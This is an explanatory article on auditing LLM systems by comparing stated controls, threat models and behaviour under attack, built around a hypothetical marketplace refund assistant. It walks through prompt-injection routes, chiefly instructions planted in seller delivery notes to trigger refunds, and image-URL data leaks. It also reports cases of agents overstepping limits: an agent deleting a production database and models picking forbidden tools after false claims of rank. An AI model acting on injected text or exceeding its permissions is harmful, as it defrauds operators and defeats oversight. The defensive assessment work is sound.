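# Finding security gaps in LLM systems by comparing stated controls, threat-model predictions and behaviour under attack

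## The three records and what comparing them can show

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies now build LLMs into software that handles customers' data and money. One way to check whether that software is secure is to compare three records: the protections the system should have, the harm analysts expect an attacker could do, and what the system does when testers attack it. A disagreement between the records may point to a security gap, and the pattern of disagreement helps locate the cause. The comparison has no settled name or standard of its own, but it combines practices that security engineers have long used on ordinary software.

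### A support assistant and its parts

An online marketplace might have a customer-support assistant that reads tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds. The marketplace rents the language model from another company, the provider, and builds the rest itself. When a ticket arrives, the marketplace's software adds it to the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends the combined text to the model. The model can answer in words or request a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs. To issue a refund, the model outputs a request with an order number and an amount, and ordinary code passes the request to the payment service.

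An LLM system is a language model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, filters, permissions and surrounding software. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) note that applications often surround the model with retrieval systems, filters and error correction, and conclude that adversarial testing has to cover the application from end to end. Testing the model alone would not show whether the payment code checks the amount of a refund.

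A control is anything that should prevent, limit or detect a harmful effect. Some controls are enforced, meaning that ordinary code or infrastructure applies them whatever the model outputs. For example, payment code can reject any refund above the price of the order. Other controls are model-interpreted, meaning that they are written in natural language and work only if the model follows them. A sentence in the system prompt that limits refunds to damaged goods is a control of this kind. A policy document may describe both kinds in nearly the same words, even though clever wording in a ticket can defeat the prompt sentence but not the payment code's check.

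Controls matter most at trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A ticket crosses one when a stranger's words enter the model's input, and a refund request crosses another when the model's output reaches the payment code. The first crossing is unusual because the model receives the developers' instructions and the stranger's words as a single text, with no dependable barrier between them.

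In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text the model reads so that the model acts on them. In direct prompt injection the attacker types the instructions into the assistant, here as part of a ticket. In indirect prompt injection the instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result. For example, outside sellers on the marketplace write delivery notes, which the order-lookup tool returns to the model. A seller could plant instructions in a note, and the customer whose ticket triggered the lookup would not know.

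The damage from a successful attack depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of LLM risks. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the 2026 list moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term covers systems with more tools, permissions or freedom to act than their job requires. An assistant that can only look up orders might leak an address, and one that can also issue refunds could lose money too.

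### What each record contains and misses

The control record lists the stated controls, meaning every control that someone has asserted in a document, a configuration file, a prompt or an interview, whether or not it works. The record may not match the system, because people change the system after describing it or never build what they described. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a review of documentation can establish that direction and guidance exist, but not that anyone implemented the controls properly.

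A threat model is a structured account of a system's assets, attackers, data flows and trust boundaries, and of what could go wrong. Analysts draw predictions from it. Each prediction states that a specific attacker can or cannot cause a specific effect, in words that a test could refute. For example, a single oversized refund would refute the prediction that "a customer with an ordinary account cannot obtain a refund larger than the price of the order".

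Threat models are incomplete because somebody has to choose what to look at. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, observes that all threat modelling takes place from a perspective. The team that builds a mobile app is best placed to deal with threats to the app, and the server team with threats to the server, so both may miss "compositional threats", which are visible only when someone looks at the whole system. He does not think widening the analysis always helps, because the people doing the work can then act on a smaller share of it.

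Observed behaviour is what the system did in a test, taken from records of its actions and effects as well as from the model's text. If the assistant writes that it has issued a refund, the payment ledger shows whether it did. This is the strongest evidence of the three, but it covers only what the testers tried. NIST points out that testers have limited time and that organisations tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt their systems, while attackers face neither limit. NIST also says that testing is less likely than examination to find weaknesses in policy and configuration.

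Suppose the marketplace's documents describe a filter that screens incoming messages for injected instructions. Testers submit forty hostile tickets and the filter stops all of them. These two records agree, so an assessor who had only them would mark the control as working. But the data-flow diagram in the threat model shows a second route to the model. The order-lookup tool returns sellers' delivery notes after the filter has run, so none of the forty tickets tested that route. The assessor writes a new prediction that an instruction in a delivery note will bypass the filter, then plants one, and the system issues a refund.

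If the attack through the delivery note had failed, the analyst would have looked too pessimistic from the prediction and the test alone. But the control record lists nothing that covers delivery notes, so the refund would have failed to go out only because the model happened to ignore the instruction. With a different wording or a new version of the model, it might follow the instruction.

Comparing the records can reveal three kinds of gap. A design oversight is the absence of an effective control for a possible attack. A provider assumption is a belief that the company supplying the model performs a security function or keeps some behaviour constant, which leaves a gap if it is false. A nullified control works alone but has no effect in the assembled system because another component cancels or bypasses it.

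### Where the method comes from

Control assessment supplies the way to compile the control record and check it. NIST publishes a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A* is the companion volume on finding out whether those controls work. An assessor has three methods:

- Examine: review, inspect or analyse documents, mechanisms and activities.
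- Interview: discuss the controls with the people who design, run or use them.
- Test: exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare actual with expected behaviour.

The fourth revision, from 2014, explains these three methods at length. NIST (2022) has since replaced it with a fifth, which keeps the same methods, according to NIST's glossary entry *assessment method*. NIST's entry *Test* still defines a test by its comparison of actual with expected behaviour.

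For each control, NIST lists separate statements that the assessor has to find true or false. For backups, one statement is that the organisation defines how often it will back up users' data, and another is that it makes the backups that often. An organisation can meet the first but not the second. For the support assistant, the equivalent statements would be "the marketplace has set a refund ceiling" and "the payment code applies the ceiling".

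Logs allow a similar check in network security. NIST describes a sensor that sits behind a firewall and records the traffic that gets through. If the sensor records activity that the firewall should have blocked, the firewall is configured wrongly, even if its written rules look good.

An assessment that starts from a list of controls can easily pass over an attack for which nobody wrote one. Threat modelling comes at the problem from the attacker's end. Shostack organises it around four questions, whose wording took shape between 2006 and 2014:

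1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by a group of practitioners, softens the last of these questions to "Did we do a good enough job?" under *What is threat modeling?*. Shostack thinks this wording is useful for beginners but draws attention away from the longer view.

The questions fit the three records fairly well. Asking what the team is working on produces a description of the system, often a data-flow diagram, and asking what can go wrong produces the raw material for predictions. Shostack stresses that "What are we going to do about it?" refers to future action, so the threat modelling may be over once the team has added the issues to its list of pending work. A protection in a threat model is therefore a plan until somebody finds it in the running system, and it should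 be recorded only as a stated control. The question about whether the team did a good job brings in evidence from attacks, because one long-run sign Shostack suggests is whether penetration tests find fewer or milder problems.

In a penetration test, assessors imitate a given class of attacker, work from the documents such an attacker would probably have, and try to get around the system's protections. NIST wants the scope fixed beforehand: the environment and the parts of it open to attack, the kind of attacker, the attacker's objective, the time and resources available, and the rules of engagement. The results show what particular people managed at a particular time. NIST treats penetration testing as a way to understand a system, find weaknesses and estimate the effort a break-in would take, and advises against viewing it as a way to verify security features. If forty attacks on the assistant's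 filter fail, the result is therefore evidence only about those attacks and the people who devised them.

The closest ancestor of the three-record comparison is probably the flaw hypothesis methodology, which Weissman called the best available practice in *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, written for the US Naval Research Laboratory. Analysts study a system's specification and documentation and list the flaws it might have. According to ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, they then rank the flaws by how probable each one is, how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much control that would give, and use the ranking to direct the penetration test. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), a set of course slides, adds a step after testing in which the team generalises from a confirmed flaw to look for others like it. According to the slides, a penetration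 study's usefulness comes from its documentation and conclusions, not from whether the attempted break-in succeeded.

The three-record comparison differs from the older method mainly in how it uses the documents. Both use them as a source of guesses about flaws, but the comparison also treats them as a list of claims, each of which the assessor has to match with something in the running system. The assessor also has to explain failed attacks as much as successful ones.

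### Guidance for AI systems in late 2026

There is still little official guidance on adapting these practices to LLMs. NIST has begun a set of control overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a set of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, selected, modified or supplemented for a particular technology. The project changed its name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and its page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The documents there are a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which classifies and forecasts. Overlays for LLM assistants and AI agents are listed as proposed use cases, so anyone assessing the marketplace's assistant has to adapt the general catalogue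 themselves.

OWASP classes its AI Testing Guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026, has a fuller procedure for attacking models, applications and agents. Its eight phases run from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation.

### Who assesses, when, and with what access

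The people who build a system can assess it, as can a separate security team, an auditor or an outside firm. NIST (2021) intended its procedures for both self-assessment and independent third parties. OWASP (2026) lists criteria for judging AI red-teaming vendors among its publications. Builders know the system best, but they share the beliefs that went into it, so an outsider is more likely to ask whether everything really passes through the filter.

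NIST suggests considering a penetration test before a new or heavily upgraded system goes into operation, after important changes to its environment, and whenever someone discovers a new type of attack that may affect it. For an LLM system, a new model version, an edited system prompt or an extra tool should count as an important change. Testers should work on a copy of the assistant where they can, since a successful attack on the live one pays out real money.

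An assessor's access determines how much of each record they can fill in. In black-box testing, the assessor sees only what a customer sees. This is realistic because, as Verma and colleagues note, anyone can attack through an application's ordinary input, while tampering with a model's training usually takes an insider or a state. But the control record is then limited to what the marketplace has published, and when an attack fails, the assessor cannot tell whether code blocked it or the model refused.

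With documents and interviews, the assessor can fill in the control record and draw the data flows properly. This is roughly grey-box access, where testers know something of the design. With source code, configuration and logs, which give white-box access, the assessor can also separate enforced controls from model-interpreted ones and confirm from the tool calls and the ledger what an attack achieved. NIST attaches more confidence to testing when testers have more access. Black-box testing can indicate that controls exist and are free of obvious errors, while white-box testing gives grounds to believe that they work as intended, consistently and over time. Even white-box access usually excludes the model itself, because commercial providers seldom open their models or their own filters to a customer's assessor.

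If the same people will test from both outside and inside, NIST recommends doing the outside tests first. Once testers have read the network architecture or system configuration, their attacks no longer show what an outsider without that information could do.

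## Recording the controls a system is said to have

Most of the work on the control record lies in finding the claims about a system's protections and wording them so that a test could prove them wrong. For the marketplace's support assistant, an assessor would look in six places:

- Architecture documents show the parts of the system and the data that passes between them, though sometimes only as somebody once planned it.
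- The system prompt holds the developers' rules for the model. The assessor needs the text that the software really sends, because the copy in a shared folder may be months old.
- Configuration files hold permissions, spending limits and filter settings.
- Contracts set out what the provider has promised, for example about how long it keeps customers' messages.
- Provider documentation describes the features on offer, including ones the marketplace never turned on.
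- Interviews bring out controls that nobody wrote down, such as an employee who looks through the largest refunds every Friday.

NIST allows an assessor who needs only basic coverage to work from a representative sample of documents, people and mechanisms. Sampling makes sense for a thousand similar laptops, but the assistant has only one system prompt and a handful of tools. The assessor should read everything, because a skipped tool may be able to pay out money.

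### Wording a claim so that a test could refute it

The marketplace might promise on its website that "customer data is protected". No test could refute this, because it leaves open whose access the marketplace means, to which data, and what stops them. The assessor breaks the promise into narrower claims, each with seven parts. One of them might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A customer logged in to an ordinary account |
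| Action | Reads, through the assistant |
| Target | Another customer's orders |
| Condition | Never allowed, whatever the customer writes |
| Enforcing component | The order service, which compares the order's owner with the logged-in account |
| Owner | The orders team |
| Source | Architecture document, March version; interview with the team's lead |

A tester can check this claim by logging in as one customer and asking for another customer's order. The same promise covers other claims, for example that the logs leave out card numbers and that outside sellers cannot see email addresses. Each claim needs its own entry, because one can be true while another is false.

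In interviews, the assessor should press for the name of the component that enforces the control. If nobody can name it, the assessor should write "unknown", because there may not be one. The owner is whoever can change the control. The source should carry a date so that a later reader can tell whether the claim predates the last redesign.

Rules that people write for LLM systems often leave out details needed to check them. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied instruction files from 64 popular software projects that use coding agents, which are LLM systems that edit code and run commands. They found 1,127 rules that a computer could in principle check by looking at files, commands and network traffic. Only 26.4% of these specified every command, path and pattern needed for the check. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which tests make up "the full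 test suite", and 9.4% depended on the task, such as whether the user had approved a change. An LLM did most of the labelling, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. In the marketplace's documents, "sensitive data" and "large refund" would also depend on context, so the assessor has to find out what they refer to before recording the claim.

### Whether a control exists, is on, and works

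"We have an injection filter" could mean that the provider sells one, that the marketplace has turned it on for the assistant, or that it stops injected instructions. Each claim needs different evidence. The provider's documentation is enough to show that the filter exists, and the assistant's configuration or a log entry from the filter shows that it is on, but only a test can show that it stops injected instructions.

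NIST makes similar distinctions for ordinary controls. Assessors using its guide check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For example, a filter could run on every message as intended and still miss most injected instructions.

The control record should state what the evidence for each claim shows. At this stage, for most controls, it will show at most that the control is switched on. Software can keep that status up to date. NIST (2016) describes automated "defect checks", which compare a control's desired state with its actual state. A nightly script could check the assistant's refund limit this way and raise an alert if somebody changes it.

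### When two documents disagree

Suppose the marketplace's refund policy requires a manager's approval above €100, the system prompt tells the model to ask for approval above €200, and the payment service has a configured limit of €500. The assessor should record all three claims, not just the strictest. The configuration that the running software loads shows what the system enforces, which here is €500. The assessor should ask the policy's owner what the marketplace intends. The difference between €100 and €500 is a finding even before any attack is tested, because a manager who has read only the policy will wrongly believe that the system enforces the €100 limit.

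Configuration files can also disagree with one another. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes settings from five levels. Anthropic lists them, from highest priority to lowest, as the organisation's managed settings, the command line, the developer's personal file for the project, the team's shared file for the project, and the developer's general file. For most settings, the value from the highest level applies, so a developer's personal project file can override the team's. Most lists are combined instead, so a short list of permitted commands in the team's file does not cancel a longer one elsewhere. If an ordinary settings file contains a malformed permission rule, Claude Code warns the user, skips the rule and applies the rest. A status command shows which files loaded, but not which file supplied each value. An assessor who read only the team's file could easily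 record a control that is not in force.

Sometimes the documents agree on the facts but contain conflicting rules. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) gives the example of one rule that stops an agent from sending emails and another that requires it to message an emergency contact when a user may harm themselves. If both rules are in a prompt and unranked, the model may resolve the conflict differently each time. The assessor should record the conflict and ask the owners which rule takes priority.

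### Enforced and model-interpreted controls

The assessor can tell an enforced control from a model-interpreted one by asking whether the control would still hold if the model output the worst request it could.

Baracaldo calls the use of prompt rules as security controls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident she describes, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. A database account without permission to delete would have prevented this whatever the agent decided. Anthropic likewise states in its Claude Code documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

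Filters are harder to classify because many are machine-learning models. Ordinary code may pass every message through the filter, but the filter's verdict is a statistical guess. It helps to record a filter as two entries, an enforced one for "every message passes through the filter" and another for "the filter recognises injected instructions".

The record also has to name the exact component that enforces a control, since each component covers only some of the ways an agent can act. In Claude Code, the operating system restricts the commands the agent runs by means of a sandbox. According to the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, the sandbox does not govern the agent's built-in tool for reading files. "The sandbox blocks access to this folder" would therefore be true of commands but false of that tool. Zheng and colleagues point out that checks on tool requests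 miss an action inside a script that the agent wrote earlier and now runs.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how the choice between the two kinds of control can affect a system under attack. The experiment used 507 tools for payments, messaging, analytics and other work, and 200 tasks that pushed an agent towards a tool outside its role. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed a higher rank for the user, and some led up to the forbidden step with an innocent request. Uppala gave each task to three models under three conditions. In the first, the model saw the permitted and forbidden tools with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, but a system prompt listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy program between the model and the tools removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it,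 and checked each call again afterwards. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of rank worked best against Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the guidance prompt and in 22% with it. In one task, an analytics agent chose a refund tool after the user claimed to be a senior finance executive.

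The proxy blocks forbidden tools whatever the model chooses, so the zeros would hold for any model as long as the proxy is sound. The results in the middle column are less general because Uppala tested one wording of the prompt on three small models that are old by late 2026. The setup also forced the model to choose a tool every time, so it could not refuse.

In a separate experiment, Uppala allowed the models to make no tool call and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil. When only the prompt restricted tool use, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of these requests, compared with 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results suggest that requiring a tool call inflated the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the table, but they do not correct the table's figures because the requests were different.

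With the same sentence in the prompt, one model chose forbidden tools nine times as often as another, so an assessor cannot infer from a prompt's wording how much protection it gives. I trust this difference between models more than any single model's rate.

### How many written rules have an enforced counterpart

Developers often write their rules for Claude Code in CLAUDE.md, a plain-language file that the model reads. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) asked how many of the security rules in such files Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, without extra code.

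In August 2026 Yan collected 481 public files from GitHub. A program picked out 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". An LLM classed 870 of them as security-related and compared each with a table of Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the 4,661, without seeing the LLM's answers or each other's.

A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule: the action, the target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and the person who has to approve it. A control did not count if it would also block many safe actions. For example, a rule against running a specific command that handles credentials has a match, because a permission setting can block that command. The rule "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match, because the built-in controls can recognise commands and file paths but cannot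 check the contents of a commit for secrets.

The estimate depended heavily on how strictly the labeller applied this definition. The LLM found a match for 16.6% of the security rules. One practitioner, who accepted a control if it could at least target the right command or path, estimated 14.3%. Under the strictest standard, after the practitioners' disagreements were settled, the estimate was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Yan therefore gives a range of about 4 to 16% and treats 4.4% as the main result.

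The LLM's usual mistake was to ignore conditions. For example, it counted a permission rule as enforcing the requirement to publish a package only when making a release. That rule can block the publishing command but cannot detect whether a release is under way. A hurried human assessor could make the same mistake.

These percentages apply only to the rules that the program found. A practitioner who read 50 of the files in full found that the program had caught 63 of 95 eligible rules, or 66.3%. Most of the projects were young and little known. The LLM's rate was higher on a second collection of files, at 25.1%, but nobody checked those labels by hand.

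The study also measures only whether a matching control exists, not whether a developer had enabled it or whether it works. A team might enforce an unmatched rule with its own script, so some of the 95.6% of rules without a match may still be protected. But the result shows that a sentence in an instruction file is poor evidence of an enforced control. A rule's wording is also of little help in predicting whether a matching control exists, because match rates for rules containing "never", "must" and similar words overlapped.

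Yan's table of controls had mistakes. One entry described a setting as restricting the agent to certain directories, but the setting grants access to additional ones. Another described a list of allowed internet domains as blocking all others, but it does so only if the developer also turns on a stricter mode. The table also left out a feature that protects credentials. Yan found that these mistakes didn't change any labels, but an assessor who relies on a setting's name could record the opposite of what it does.

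### What a prompt can express and a fixed check cannot

Some prompt rules belong in the control record because they are too vague to enforce in code. Baracaldo gives the example of a rule against flattering users into delusions. No deterministic mechanism exists for this, so she accepts an unreliable one as the best available. Of the 1,361 rules that Zheng and colleagues collected, 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style, which no check on files or commands could detect. A marketplace might also want its assistant to be wary of a customer whose story keeps changing, and only something that understands the story can apply that rule.

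Enforced rules can also fail to capture what an organisation intends. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents a system that enforces limits on an agent's tools, the values it passes to them and the flow of information. The system leaves out open-ended rules that need interpretation, and it is only as good as the policy somebody writes to express the organisation's intentions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody can directly check that a formal policy permits exactly what the original natural-language rule did, because that rule is ambiguous.

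Prompts are also the only kind of control that many people can write. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in commercial products relied on the model's compliance, while none of the academic proposals did. End users mostly wrote their rules in ordinary language, and most of those rules depended on the model.

These are good reasons to use prompts for judgement and guidance, but much weaker reasons to leave a refund limit in a prompt, since a few lines of code can compare a refund with the limit. Such checks do not have to make a system less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which short checks of tool requests and database contents improved both safety and the share of tasks completed. However, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) names the friction that formal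 enforcement caused in field testing as a critical challenge.

Many rules mix the two kinds. Under "Refund damaged goods up to the price of the order", the model has to judge whether the goods are damaged, while code can check the refund against the order price. The assessor should enter these as separate controls and record what would happen if the model ignored the one it interprets. If the payment service enforces the price limit, the worst case for a single order is a full refund for undamaged goods.

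### Checking the list against known threats

A published list of threats can help the assessor find attacks that no stated control covers. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US nonprofit MITRE, takes its list mainly from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attack techniques against AI systems. It matches each threat to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and describes the risk that would remain. It selects 100 controls in all.

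The mapping divides a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and networks), the AI platform (the software around the model), the AI model, and the AI data used to train and tune it. The entries most relevant to the support assistant are these:

| Threat | Environment | AI platform | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Access enforcement | Access enforcement, malicious code protection, monitoring, input validation | None |
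| Indirect prompt injection | None | Least privilege, review of audit records, restrictions on changes, malicious code protection, monitoring, input validation | None |
| Excessive agency | Least privilege, least functionality | Separation of duties, least privilege, least functionality | Least functionality |

Least privilege means giving each user or component only the permissions its work requires, and least functionality means leaving out unneeded features. For prompt injection, all the controls are outside the model. Kressel and colleagues still expect some risk to remain, because injected text can come from any data source the organisation does not control.

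To use the mapping, an organisation selects the controls that apply, adapts them to its own circumstances, assigns them to parts of the system and documents them in its security plan. For the marketplace, "least privilege" could become the claim that the order-lookup tool's database account can read orders but not change them. For "input validation", the assessor asks which component checks the sellers' delivery notes. If nobody can name one, the assessor leaves the entry blank and returns to the question in the threat model.

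SAFE-AI also contains interview questions with sample answers. One question is which controls keep an LLM from having too much autonomy, and the sample answer is a sentence with blanks for the relevant processes and permissions. A system owner could fill the blanks with a line from the system prompt and seem to have answered. A sensible follow-up is to ask which component would block a disallowed action and to request its configuration.

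The mapping reflects its authors' judgement in April 2025. NIST plans to complete the official overlays in 2027, according to its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026).

The owner field is harder to fill in when the model is rented. Kressel and colleagues say the controls on an AI service are typically hybrid, meaning the provider carries out part of a control and the customer does the rest. They want the security plan to state exactly who does what. For input validation, the provider might screen messages for dangerous content while the marketplace checks delivery notes for instructions. The assessor should record these as two claims with two owners, because with a single entry each company could assume the other was checking the notes.

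## Turning a threat model into predictions that tests can refute

The assessor predicts which attacks the controls will have to stop by tracing text through the system, from the places where an attacker can write it to the actions it could trigger. Each route produces at least one prediction.

### Following text through the system

The work starts with a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists four kinds of item that all styles of the diagram share: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In a diagram of the marketplace's support assistant, customers and sellers are external entities, the model and the payment service are processes, and the order database is a data store. Arrows show the data flowing between them.

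Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says the diagram has to match the running system, and it treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. In the assistant, this code combines the system prompt, the ticket and whatever the order-lookup tool returns. A single arrow labelled "prompt" would hide that different people write these texts.

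Next, the assessor marks who can write to each text the model reads. The customer writes the ticket. The seller writes the product title and delivery note in the order record, and the buyer may have added a gift message. If the model also reads a summary of the customer's earlier tickets, the customer has influenced that too, even though a model wrote it. Brauchler (2025) points out in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that an attacker's text stays untrusted even after ordinary code has reformatted it or a second model has screened it.

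Brauchler's rule is that a model deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because models often ignore planted instructions, but it is a good rule for tracing paths before anyone knows which instructions the model will ignore.

The assessor then lists the effects the model's output can have. The assistant can look up orders and pay refunds, but its replies alone can also do harm. If the customer's browser displays images in replies, an image's web address can carry details of the conversation to whoever runs the server that hosts the image. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) describes an exploit of this kind against Google's Bard chatbot, in which a malicious document made the model leak the chat history.

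To find the paths between texts and effects, Brauchler's slides use a table with the sources of the model's input on one side and the consumers of its output on the other. The assessor looks for an attacker who can write to a source and wants to reach a consumer. Here is a small version for the assistant, with the controls expected to stop each path:

| Text the model reads | Look up someone else's order | Issue an improper refund | Show an outside image in the reply |
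|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, written by the customer | Input filter; ownership check in the order service | Input filter; prompt rule on damaged goods; €500 limit in the payment service | Input filter; little to gain, since the customer can already read the reply |
| Delivery note, written by a seller | Ownership check in the order service | Prompt rule on damaged goods; €500 limit in the payment service | None found |

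The filter is missing from the second row because the filter runs before the order lookup. The cell with no control needs attention even before testing.

A real system can have dozens of such cells, so the assessor has to decide where to start. Microsoft suggests asking what the system should never do, then ranking threats by impact alone. It argues that multiplying impact by likelihood hides rare disasters, since behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. The marketplace's assistant handles only 2,000 tickets a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur by accident about once in 500 days. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it every day, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

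### One path, step by step

Suppose a seller has an accomplice with an ordinary customer account, and they want a refund for goods that arrived in perfect condition. Their route runs through the delivery note:

1. The accomplice buys something from the seller, who writes an instruction to issue a refund in the delivery note. The form accepts any text.
2. The accomplice opens a harmless-looking ticket about the order. The input filter finds nothing wrong with it.
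3. The order-lookup tool returns the record to the model, with the note in it. No control checks it here.
4. The model decides whether to request a refund. The only obstacle here is the system prompt's rule on damaged goods.
5. The payment service compares the amount with its €500 limit and pays out if the amount is lower.

At the fourth step, the assessor should again treat the model as an attacker, an approach that Brauchler's 2024 article calls "models as threat actors". An attacker in the model's place could get any refund up to €500, because the payment service's limit would be the only control.

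The exercise also shows that the marketplace's documents leave open whether the €500 limit applies to each refund, each order or each day. If it applies to each refund, two refunds of €400 on the same order would both go through.

### The form of a prediction

A usable prediction has five parts: the attacker, the entry point, the effect, the expected obstacle, and the result that would refute it. The path above gives three predictions. In each, the attacker is a seller with an accomplice and the entry point is the delivery note.

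| Effect | Expected obstacle | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The pair can obtain a €300 refund for undamaged goods | Prompt rule, which will probably fail | No such refund in the payment ledger after 50 attempts with different wordings |
| The pair cannot obtain a single refund above €500 | Limit in the payment service | One refund above €500 in the ledger |
| The pair can obtain more than €500 in several refunds on one order | None found | The payment service rejects the refund that would take the total above €500 |

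The test has to use the attacker and entry point in the prediction. If testers use an administrator's account to change the order record, they learn nothing about what sellers can do. The predicted effect has to be something testers can confirm from the system's records, so "the pair can compromise the assistant" is too vague.

The expected obstacle matters most when an attack fails. Suppose testers try fifty times to obtain a refund above €500 and never succeed. The second prediction seems to hold, but the logs might show that the model never requested more than €300. In that case, the attempts never tested the payment service's limit, which might not exist. To check it, the testers should send a request for more than €500 directly to a test copy of the payment service.

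A prediction that something can happen is harder to refute than a prediction that it cannot, because after fifty failed attempts the next one might still work. The prediction should therefore state the number of attempts, and not finding the effect refutes it only for that number.

Some predictions are not worth the effort of testing. Brauchler (2024) gives the example of attacks that reprogram a model to perform a different task. He considers these attacks difficult outside academic settings and would assess them by interviewing the system's architect. The assessor should still record such a prediction and mark it as untested.

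### Why predictions need a date

The assessor should write and date the predictions before testing begins, because people can easily interpret a result to suit their hopes once they have seen it. Suppose the assistant answers a planted instruction by offering the accomplice a €10 voucher. A tester who hoped to break the system might count that as an improper refund, while the team that built it might call it good customer service. If the prediction specifies a €300 refund in the ledger, the voucher does not confirm it, and the assessor can write a separate prediction about vouchers.

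A date also helps the marketplace diagnose a successful attack, because it can check whether the analysts foresaw it. Their memories are weak evidence, since people tend to remember having worried about an attack all along once it has succeeded. If the analysts foresaw the attack and named a control that would stop it, the control failed or never ran. If they didn't foresee it, the threat model has a gap, and there may be others near it.

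Testers should follow up new ideas that they have as they work. They can add a prediction with a new date and leave the old ones unchanged. An ordinary version-control system keeps the dates and the earlier wording. Storing the model version, system prompt and tool settings with the predictions also helps, since a prediction about last month's prompt may not apply to today's.

### STRIDE, the OWASP lists, ATLAS and attack-defence trees

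Tracing paths works only for attacks the analysts can imagine. Several published aids can prompt them to think of others.

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Analysts go through the diagram and ask which of these threats could affect each item. For the payment service, they would ask whether another program could impersonate the assistant, whether someone could alter a refund request on its way, and whether the logs would prove who asked for the refund.

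These ordinary questions still matter in a system with an LLM. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and stresses that LLM systems inherit the threats of common software and face new ones. It mentions a flaw in open-source software used by ChatGPT that leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details. But STRIDE gives little help with prompt injection. An analyst could classify a fraudulent refund as tampering or elevation of privilege, but neither label would lead them to look at delivery notes.

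The OWASP lists include the newer attacks by name. The 2026 list for LLM applications puts prompt injection first. Its ten categories also include hidden context exposure and improper output handling, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*. Improper output handling would lead the assessor to ask what other software does with the model's replies, and so to the problem of outside images.

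OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). It covers poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, failures that spread through automated systems, and "human-agent trust exploitation", in which a confident explanation misleads the person who has to approve an action. That last risk suggests another attack path for the marketplace. If managers approve large refunds after reading the model's summary of the case, a delivery note could influence the summary and lead a manager to approve the refund in good faith.

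The order of the lists is a poor guide to the risks in any particular system. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection still came first, although relatively few incidents were recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The experts may be overestimating the risk, or companies may be failing to notice or report attacks. Either way, the marketplace should choose what to test from its own diagram, because the lists don't account for which tools its assistant has.

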